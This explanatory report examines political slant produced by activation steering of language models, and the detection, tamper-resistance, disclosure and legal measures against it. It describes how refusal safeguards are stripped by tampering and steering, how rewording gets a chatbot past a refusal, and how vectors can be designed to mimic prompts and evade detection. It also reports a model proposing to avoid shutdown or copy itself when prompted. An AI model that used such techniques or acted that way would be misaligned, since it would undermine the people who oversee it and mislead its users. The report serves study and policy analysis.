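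### Finding the cause of a slant

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Outsiders could see the slant without a statistical test, but they had to rely on xAI to explain it. Kröger and Barkett attribute the episode to a biased system prompt, which they could not use in their experiments because it never became public.

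The cause of a chatbot's political slant matters when someone has to take responsibility for it. If a company's chatbot runs on another developer's model, the slant could come from the developer's training data, the company's fine-tuning or system prompt, or a steering vector. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that outputs alone are not always enough to identify the cause.

The proof is short. For a given prompt, let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives to each possible next word w. Let Q(w) be the probability that the operator wants instead. The only condition is that Q can't include a word that the original model would never choose. Before the software converts scores into probabilities, the operator adds this amount to the score of each word:

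log(Q(w) / P(w))

Adding an amount to a score multiplies the word's probability by e raised to that amount, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is

P(w) × Q(w) / P(w) = Q(w)

The Q(w) already add up to 1, so they need no rescaling, and the service now produces exactly the probabilities the operator wanted. A second service whose model learned Q(w) in training would give the same answers with the same probabilities without any intervention.

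For example, suppose the original model completes "The new tax will be a" with "benefit" 60% of the time and "burden" 40% of the time. One operator adds log(0.8/0.6), about 0.29, to the score of "benefit" and log(0.2/0.4), about −0.69, to the score of "burden". The probabilities become 80% and 20%. Another operator fine-tunes the model until it gives the same probabilities without any change to the scores. Someone who sees only the completions can't tell which operator used which method, however many they collect.

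Camargo's proof covers changes to the word scores at the end of the computation, and the paper extends the idea to activation steering only in general terms. The extension is simple for a constant steering vector, because adding αv to the residual stream after a given layer, at every token, has the same effect as always adding αv to the output of that layer's MLP. A model with that constant built into its weights would match the steered model on every prompt, with no intervention while it runs.

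This means a steered model and a retrained one can be impossible to tell apart, although many real pairs will differ. For instance, a badly chosen steering strength produces broken text that careful fine-tuning would avoid, but such signs are clues at best. Camargo gives no evidence that any major company secretly steers its chatbot.

To find the cause, an auditor needs more than the answers:

| Access | What the auditor can learn |
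|---|---|
| The original weights | Whether the slant was already in the released model |
| Token probabilities from the service | How far the service departs from the original, with far fewer questions |
| The operator's prompts, code and running system | Whether a system prompt, steering vector or other change is in use |
| A signed record from secure hardware | Whether the system that answered is the one the operator declared |

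The signed record is called attestation. Special hardware creates a digital fingerprint of the weights, settings and code, along with the steering vectors and other run-time changes, then signs the fingerprint together with the time. An auditor who has inspected the declared system can check that its fingerprint matches that of the system serving the public. If the operator later swaps in a different vector, the fingerprint changes.

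Attestation can't show that a declared vector is politically neutral, as Camargo points out, so someone still has to test what the vector does. Attestation also requires the operator's cooperation or a law that compels it. A company with a public chatbot might accept such checks, but someone running a network of false accounts would not.

### Training a model to report steering

Steering changes a model's activations, so the model itself might be able to report it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models to do this, fine-tuning each on 500 concepts. In half of the examples, they added the vector for a concept such as "London" to the model's activations and trained the model to name the concept. In the others, they combined a vector with a prompt that suggested a different concept, added random numbers to the activations, or left the activations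 unchanged.

They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The results for five of the seven were:

| Model | Steering detected before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% |

Qwen 2.5 32B also named the right concept 71% of the time. None of the models reported steering when their activations were unaltered. According to Fonseca Rivera and Africa, an earlier study found such reports unreliable in Claude models without this training.

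The trained models detected only vectors that resembled those used in their training. Gemma detected 89% of vectors made from a difference of means and 91% of those from a standard probe, the two most common methods. It detected only 1% from another method, whose vectors pointed in quite different directions. It also missed almost all vectors at low strengths, so it might not report a slight political lean. The experiments used everyday concepts and added each vector at a single token, whereas viewpoint steering usually acts throughout the answer.

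The training seriously damaged some models. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83% to 13%, and its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 74% to 51%. Reducing the effect of the fine-tuning by a tenth preserved the detection rate but raised the scores only to 33% and 58%.

The trained models were also easier to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, before and after the training. The share of responses that gave the intended wrong answer rose in every model, from 14% to 40% in Gemma and from 21% to 35% in Qwen 2.5 32B. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models produce gibberish, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the computation behind a model's report of steering is largely separate from the one that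 produces its answer, so detecting a vector does nothing to cancel it. An operator might even prefer a trained model, since it stays coherent at higher steering strengths.

This kind of detection gives little protection against viewpoint steering, because the operator who steers the model also chooses which model to run. Developers could train new releases to report steering, but the operator could keep using an open-weight model without this training. The operator also controls what users see, so if a chatbot did report the steering, the software could remove that sentence before anyone read it.

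The method could help a company that runs its own model and worries that an employee or intruder has added a steering vector. But the method makes the chatbot worse at mathematics, and the company can already check for a vector by inspecting its code and comparing the chatbot's answers with those of a clean copy.

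## Whether safeguards in the weights can stop steering

A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards in its weights. Developers designed these mainly to keep models from helping with serious crimes. Political slant is a different problem, and there are reasons to doubt that any safeguard in the weights could prevent it.

### What the safeguards were built to stop

Refusal training, the most familiar safeguard, trains the model to refuse harmful requests. This works against someone who simply types such a request, but the information the model withholds remains in the weights.

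Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a model refusing harmful requests after someone has changed it. Some methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights until the attack stops working. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text produces activations in a quite different direction from before, so that later layers can't use them.

Data filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without text related to biological weapons. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They still knew little about the filtered subject after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about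 it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge by altering the models' activations. This raised the models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on a version that made them assess each answer separately, so they may only have become better at guessing. A steering vector can push a model towards something the model already represents, but its few thousand numbers are too few to hold a textbook's worth of missing facts.

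However, filtered models could still answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with such a passage.

### How well refusals survive

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. It tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 trials for each kind to find the best settings. It considered only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test. An automatic scorer rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help).

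Someone with the weights could get all 21 models to answer harmful requests while keeping most of their abilities. Each model's worst harmfulness score was above 0.74. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's knowledge-test score from about 0.45 to 0.18. In smaller experiments, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter.

The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced the score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might stop a casual user but not a determined one.

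Only one of the nine kinds of tampering acted on the model's internal representations instead of its weights, and its effect on models with seven or eight billion parameters was comparatively mild. But steering can have a much stronger effect. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) tested a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers had trained to withstand changes to its activations. The model refused all 572 harmful requests, even under a simple prompt-based attack, but when steered it complied with 91% of them, according to a crude check for set phrases.

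The review of open problems by Casper and colleagues describes a similar gap. Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but in other researchers' tests the best methods withstood several hundred. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. They conclude that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them more laborious.

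### Why viewpoints are harder to guard

All of these safeguards require the developer to specify what the model should never do or know, which is difficult for lawful political arguments. The open-weight models that Kowal and colleagues tested argued for controversial positions on request, so there may be no refusal for a steering vector to overcome.

A developer could train a model to refuse requests to argue one side, but it would also refuse students preparing for a debate and voters who want to hear the other side. Training it to give balanced answers by default would restrict users less. Either way, the safeguard would be a behavior added by training, much like the refusals that Hossain and colleagues removed.

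Data filtering is even less suitable. To make a model unable to argue against rent control, a developer would have to remove the arguments from the newspapers, parliamentary debates and economics textbooks in its training data. The model would then be unable to explain the debate. It might still reconstruct the case, because it would know about rents and housing supply and would have learned how to argue from texts on other subjects. An operator could also supply any missing facts in the prompt, as Kim and colleagues did for the nuclear energy law.

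Research on other kinds of filtering supports this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models less robust to certain hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. They hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or following a particular set of principles. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. A political viewpoint is more like a set of principles than like precise knowledge such as a laboratory procedure.

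The data needed to get around the safeguard is also much easier to find. O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of good training data will hold back people who want to restore dangerous knowledge. Even the fairly harmless collection of biology texts and test questions they used cost its makers over $200,000. Partisan writing, such as the tweets Tam used, is free and plentiful.

### Making the model insensitive to a vector

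A developer might instead try to make the model ignore steering vectors. A short calculation shows why this is difficult. For a small steering strength, the change in the scores of the possible next words is approximately

change in scores ≈ αJv

As before, αv is what steering adds to the activation. J is a table of how much each word's score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this approximation in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* and note that its error grows with the square of α.

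In the earlier toy model, the rows of J are the two words' output vectors, (1, 0.5, 0) for "benefit" and (−1, 0.5, 0) for "burden". Multiplying J by v = (1, 0, 0) gives a change of +1 for "benefit" and −1 for "burden". To block this vector, the developer has to make the two changes equal, because equal changes leave the probabilities as they were. The simplest way is to give both words the output vector (0, 0.5, 0), which makes Jv zero, so steering along v has no effect.

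However, an ordinary instruction also works by changing activations. Suppose the prompt asks for a column opposing the tax, and this changes the activation from (0.2, 1.0, 0.5) to (−0.8, 1.0, 0.5). In the original toy model, the probability of "benefit" falls from 60% to 17%, as it should. In the protected model, it is 50% with or without the instruction, so the change that blocks the vector also prevents the model from taking a side when a user asks it to.

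A real model has far more directions available than this, so a developer could try to separate the two effects by blocking the known vector and letting instructions act through another direction. But the operator makes the vector after the release, by comparing the finished model's activations for and against a position. This comparison would pick up whatever direction the model now uses.

Blocking a list of known vectors wouldn't work either, because many different vectors have the same effect. In the toy model, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 7) change the scores equally, since neither word's score depends on the third number. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that this holds for real models within the approximation, as long as J maps some directions to zero.

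The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B are less convincing than the mathematics. The researchers made vectors for five traits, such as formality, in two ways, and the two versions produced nearly the same text. For one trait, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions and still gave similar results. The vectors may have been equivalent, or neither may have had much effect.

A better defence might have the later layers attend to the prompt and respond to a political direction only if the prompt contains an instruction. Jv would then be near zero without the instruction and large with it. The calculation above doesn't rule this out, because J describes only small changes around one activation, while an instruction can change many activations at once by a large amount. The approximation may also be inaccurate for vectors as large as Tam's.

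The case against blocking viewpoint vectors therefore rests on reasoning about how models work, and a clever design might overcome it. But the design would have to withstand an operator who can inspect every layer and add a different vector to each. The operator could also still type an instruction telling the model to adopt the viewpoint.

### Breaking down on unusual activations

A developer could also train a model to write nonsense whenever its activations looked unnatural. This has some theoretical support. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under realistic assumptions, the activations of a steered model almost never exactly match those produced by any prompt, because the number of possible prompts is finite while activations can take a continuous range of values.

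They also looked for matching prompts in three models with about one billion parameters or fewer, using an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in turn. It recovered the prompt from ordinary activations, but for steered ones it found no match even for the first token. The steered activations were far from those of any token it tried, and the closest match was usually the original prompt.

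However, steered activations can fool a safeguard without exactly matching natural ones. If prompts could produce only multiples of 0.001, a random number would almost never be one of them but would always be within 0.0005 of one. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close steered activations can come to natural ones. They tested vectors that removed refusals or gave the model an evil persona, none of which were designed to look natural.

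An operator could make steering harder for a safeguard to detect by designing a vector that closely imitates the effect of a prompt. The method by Heyman and Vandeputte already trains steering to imitate prompts. In principle the imitation could be perfect, because adding the full change that an instruction makes to the activations at each token reproduces the prompted activations exactly.

A strict safeguard would also raise false alarms. People give models unusual prompts in many languages, and they compress downloaded models to save memory, which alters the activations slightly. A model that broke down whenever its activations were slightly irregular would fail many honest users. A more tolerant safeguard would probably let through a weak steering vector that imitates an instruction. Nobody appears to have measured whether there is a useful setting between the two.

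Circuit breaking is the closest existing method, but it responds to a text's subject, not to how natural the activations are. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, it quickly stopped working when the model was trained further on ordinary Wikipedia text. If a developer used it to block political arguments, the model might also become unable to summarise them.

### Control for developers and for everyone else

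Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, describes a general dilemma behind these difficulties. Developers want to change a model's behaviour reliably without giving attackers the same power, but with open weights both have much the same tools. In one experiment, short additions to the prompt easily steered Qwen3 30B in either direction. The model proposed things like avoiding shutdown or copying itself 82% of the time with an addition that encouraged such behaviour, and 3% of the time with one that forbade it.

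Some researchers are trying to give one party more control than another. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with a separate channel for control signals. The channel carries combinations of 844 features that describe the text to come, and the model learns to rely on them from the start of training. Because ordinary text can't alter the channel, the model's behaviour was much harder to override with hostile prompts than that of comparable models.

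This would help a company that runs the model and wants to stop users from changing the settings. But anyone who downloads such a model also gets the control channel, and could use it to choose a slant that users couldn't easily override. Similarly, Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training taught models to report steering but also made them easier to steer.

### Resistance that nobody trained

The best evidence that a model can resist steering comes from a model that nobody had trained to resist it. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards unrelated subjects. They chose steering strengths at which the first attempt would score about 30 out of 100. Another model then checked whether the steered model had explicitly started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and whether the new attempt was better.

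When steered, Llama 3.3 70B started its answer again in 7.4% of 4,877 cases. The new attempt was better about half the time, so the model recovered in 3.8% of all answers. The four smaller models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, each recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models started again in 7,892 answers, so the steering must have triggered the restarts. The true recovery rate could be higher because the test missed any recovery that the model didn't announce.

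Off-topic text itself seems to trigger most self-corrections. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. If the trigger is off-topic text, viewpoint steering would probably not set off corrections, because a one-sided answer about rent control is still on topic.

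McKenzie and colleagues found some resistance to steering that the model's reading of the preceding text may not fully explain. With steering still on, the model stayed on topic better after its own correction than after an equally long passage of ordinary on-topic text that they supplied. On a separate scale, the average scores were 54.5 after a correction and 30.4 after the supplied passage, compared with 8.7 for steered answers with neither. The model's own correction may simply have been a better reminder of the task, or something inside the model may have been counteracting the steering vector.

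People can strengthen a model's resistance to steering to some extent. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. But an operator with a political aim controls the prompt and would leave that instruction out. A developer could build the habit into the weights instead. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed. They didn't steer the model during this training, though doing so might have produced better results.

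Even if the 3.8% rate applied to political steering, it would be a minor nuisance for an operator, who could discard the texts in which the model interrupted itself. Stronger resistance might also block helpful steering, such as the vectors that Nadeem and colleagues used to make models more neutral, because a model can't distinguish harmful vectors from helpful ones.

### Models that people can run but not modify

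If a safeguard in the weights can't stop steering, a developer could restrict access to the weights and activations. Several formats fall between an open release and an ordinary online service:

| Format | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split deployment | The user runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest | A delay at every step of writing |
| Hardware locking | The model runs only on approved, secure chips | Specialised equipment |
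| Homomorphic encryption | The computer calculates with encrypted numbers that it can't read | Far too slow for large models |
| Online service | The developer runs the whole model | No private or offline use |

Casper and colleagues discuss the first three mainly as temporary steps before a full release, and none is ready for wide use with large language models. Current encryption tools can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Llama 3.1 8B is at least 80 times larger. In a split deployment, users might be able to reconstruct the withheld layers, and researchers don't know how hard this would be for a large model.

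Split deployment is also vulnerable to steering because the user's computer and the server have to exchange activations, and the user could add a vector to these before sending them on. The developer would have to check the incoming activations, which raises the earlier problem of telling a steered activation from a natural one.

Hoscilowicz concludes that withholding the weights is the only widely used way to limit what attackers can do to a model while its developer keeps full control. But this would hurt users, who could no longer run the model without sending their data to a company, adapt it freely to a neglected language, or keep using a version that the developer has withdrawn.

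Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give an idea of how many people might be affected. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. GitHub, a website for software developers, counted nearly 150,000 open projects involving generative AI in 2024, almost double the 2023 total, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of the economic value of open-weight models. They recommend basing the openness of each release on how safe the developer can show it to be.

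Researchers would lose even more, since both the political steering experiments and audits like the one by Zhu and colleagues require the weights. A restricted format could let approved researchers see more than ordinary users, but someone would have to decide whom to approve.

Locking a model's weights would do little to prevent viewpoint steering. A locked model would still follow a system prompt telling it to argue for one side, and a company that runs its own closed model could still steer it. A developer might have good reasons to withhold a model that could help people make weapons, but the risk of viewpoint steering adds little to those reasons. New locked formats also can't affect copies that people already have.

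## Warnings, disclosure rules and law

An operator who holds a model's weights can get around the safeguards built into them, so other protections have to act on the audience, the platforms or the operator. Two studies from August and September 2026 tested ways to make chatbot users more wary. The European Union's new disclosure rules began to apply in the same months.

### Telling people what a chatbot is for

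Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK talk with an OpenAI model about one of 60 policy stances. They took the stances from the large trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, mostly choosing ones on which chatbots had been especially persuasive. The chatbot argued for the stance with facts and evidence, and its instructions told it to hide that it was trying to persuade. The researchers randomly varied only what people saw around the chat window:

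| Notice | Average rise in support (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

Every participant talked with the chatbot, so the before-and-after changes don't isolate its persuasive effect, but the notices can still be compared. Revealing the purpose roughly halved the shift, while the label alone made no meaningful difference.

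The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked with an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. A label might have more effect on a social media post, where readers could otherwise assume a person wrote the text.

People who learned the chatbot's purpose also found the conversation more manipulative and the campaign's methods less acceptable, so few campaigns would disclose that purpose voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a notice depends on what the operator reports, and they recommend making it binding and open to audit.

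Steering makes disclosure harder. The notice in the trial quoted the chatbot's system prompt, but a steered chatbot may have no such instruction. A rule that only required operators to publish their prompts would not reveal a slant produced by steering, and an auditor can't always identify the cause of a slant from the answers alone. The rule would also have to cover the operator's purpose and any changes made while the model runs.

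### A warning that needs no cooperation

A general warning doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively.

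They tested it in two trials with 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions. The model usually argued against the person's starting position. Some participants in the second trial also learned which side the model would take.

Across both trials, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The general warning alone cut it by 46%. The average reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because views on some topics hardly moved even without a warning. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

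Telling people which side the model would argue had no detectable benefit beyond that of the general warning. Together with the British trial, this suggests that warnings help by making people aware that a chatbot may have a motive, even if they don't know the details.

A school, a newspaper or an election authority could give such a warning. However, participants in the trials read it just before the conversation, and nobody knows whether it would still work weeks later. The operator of a covertly biased chatbot is unlikely to show users the warning before they start. The trials also did not test whether the warning makes people resist accurate arguments as much as misleading ones, which would be a serious drawback.

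### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers, who develop an AI system and offer it or put it into use under their own name, and deployers, who use one. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model is the provider of that chatbot.

Article 5 of the Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions for the ban on manipulation, all of which must hold:

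1. Someone offers an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A covertly biased chatbot could meet the second condition, especially if it gives false information. The third and fourth are harder to meet. The Commission excludes lawful persuasion, and the harms it lists are mainly physical, psychological and financial, though it accepts that wider harm to society can add to these harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that political targeting may have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm in this sense.

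It is also unclear, as Camargo points out, how a law written for more visible manipulation applies to a slant whose effects are small and matter only in total, such as the one-point shift in the eight-week covert trial.

The Commission also expects deployers not to bypass a provider's safety guardrails to do something the Article prohibits. Steering a model out of its trained neutrality could count as such a bypass, but only if the resulting use meets all four conditions. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

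According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the two bans lawmakers added in 2026 cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not political persuasion.

### The European duty to disclose AI

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is easier to violate but requires less. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text so that software can detect it. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Deployers must label AI-written text that informs the public about matters such as politics. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

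None of these duties requires a company to disclose its chatbot's slant. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a chatbot's notice has to reveal only that the user is talking with a machine. A similar label made no difference in the British trial. A company could therefore steer its chatbot to the right on immigration and still comply with Article 50 by disclosing that the chatbot is an AI.

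The rules are stricter for automated accounts. The Commission counts bots on social networks as interactive systems, and it says AI agents should reveal that they are artificial and whom they act for. A network of false personas that replied to voters automatically would break the rule for interactive systems, but the rule would not apply if a person copied the model's replies into the conversation.

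The labelling duty also has a large exception. Text needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, including its facts, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign that checks its steered essays and publishes them under its own name can therefore omit the label, but a website that posts unreviewed AI-generated articles about EU policy must include it.

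The labelling duty doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use. According to Conventus Law, the draft guidelines would have denied this exemption to someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The final guidelines list personal deepfakes shared on social media among the exempt uses. A hobbyist who posts steered essays therefore probably has no duty to label them, while someone who regularly earns money from posting them or posts them for a campaign does. The exemption covers only deployers, so a private person who built an automated account might still have duties as its provider.

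Article 50 does not cover developers who release only a model, because a set of weights is not a complete AI system. The Commission merely encourages them to build marking into their models.

The Act classes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote as high-risk and sets stricter rules for them. A company that built a chatbot for that purpose would have duties such as risk management and human oversight. But lawmakers have postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

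### Duties on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake or automated accounts. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. This can lead a platform to remove a network of steered bots, whoever runs it, but the duty falls on the platform rather than the bots' operator.

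The Act doesn't cover a chatbot on a company's own website in the same way unless the service counts as a very large platform or search engine. Camargo suggests using the Act's transparency rules for recommendation systems as a model for chatbots, which also select what people see. Operators would then have to disclose any setting that systematically favours certain arguments.

### State rules in the United States

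California's bot law, in force since 2019, comes closest to addressing steered text. It prohibits using an automated account to mislead people in California about the account's artificial identity in order to influence their vote. The law applies to individuals as well as companies, but an operator can comply by disclosing that the account is automated. It doesn't cover text that a person posts by hand.

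By the end of 2025, more than two dozen states also had laws on AI in election messages. Most of these concern deepfakes, meaning realistic images, audio or video of things that never happened. Deepfake laws would not cover an essay against rent control, and they usually wouldn't cover an invented written quotation.

Some of the broader laws have failed in court. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content. One required large platforms to block or label such content, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted people who spread it, and the judge found that this violated the First Amendment.

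The main rules reach different people:

| Rule | Private person running a steered model | Company running a slanted chatbot | Developer that only releases weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Rarely; personal use is exempt unless criminal | Only if significant harm is likely | No |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Usually not, except perhaps for automated accounts | Yes, but it must disclose the AI, not the slant | No |
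| Digital Services Act | Only through the platform's own measures | Only if the service is a very large platform or search engine | No |
| California's bot law | Yes, for a disguised bot meant to sway votes | Yes, on the same terms | No |
| State deepfake laws | Rarely for text | Rarely for text | No |

All of these rules leave a gap for foreign operators. The AI Act covers providers and deployers abroad if people in the EU use the output, but an operation that already hides its identity has little reason to label its work.

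### What developers have promised

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, addresses developers. Its safety chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

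But the safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³

This is about one-fourteenth of the threshold, so the code's duties on manipulation would not normally apply to the model in Tam's experiment. They could apply to the largest open-weight models. Under the code, developers of those models should use protections that withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the model is released. Such attacks could include steering, although the code's examples are fine-tuning and jailbreaking (using prompts to get around safeguards).

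A person who steers a model does not take over the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation, and steering involves no training.

Companies' safety frameworks differ on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it mainly to usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Meta's February 2025 framework focused on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. None of these versions set a specific limit on steering released weights towards a political position.

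Some model licences have broader restrictions on paper. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 prohibit disinformation and passing off the model's output as human writing, which would cover many false-identity campaigns. But Meta can't monitor downloaded copies, and many other open-weight models have licences without such restrictions.

Even on a closed service, rewording a request can stop a model from refusing to argue for a position. Before their trial, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the chatbot refused in five of ten test runs to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". When they changed the wording to say that some of these people "may pay more tax", it complied every time.

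### Restriction and free speech

The main argument for restricting covert steering is that users don't know it is happening. People can discount a newspaper's slant if they know about it, but someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax bill may believe the answer is impartial. Camargo also describes a hypothetical system that steers more strongly for users who seem receptive and more weakly for those likely to resist. Users would struggle to notice this by comparing answers.

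The case against disclosure rules starts with the text itself, which is usually lawful. A person may write a one-sided essay on immigration and post it anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. Someone who uses a steered model to write a leaflet could claim much the same right, particularly if they find it hard to put their views into words.

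A ban on slanted models would also require somebody to define a neutral one. Governments have an interest in that definition, and the law could give officials the power to demand the political steering it was meant to prevent. Camargo's examples include a state that makes chatbots favour its approved account of public policy.

Disclosure is easier to defend because it leaves people free to argue. EU law already requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose extending this approach to chatbots. In the US, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for election advertising in *Citizens United* (2010), while striking down limits on corporate spending. But in the British trial, disclosure halved the effect of a chatbot that argued with facts and evidence, and an honest public health campaign might lose as much influence as a dishonest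 one.

The free-speech objection is strongest against rules for private individuals and weakest against requiring companies to disclose that they have deliberately slanted a chatbot they present as impartial. This requirement should cover prompts and fine-tuning as well as steering. A rule that covered only steering would burden researchers who use it to study or reduce bias, while an operator could avoid the rule by producing the same slant with a paragraph of instructions.
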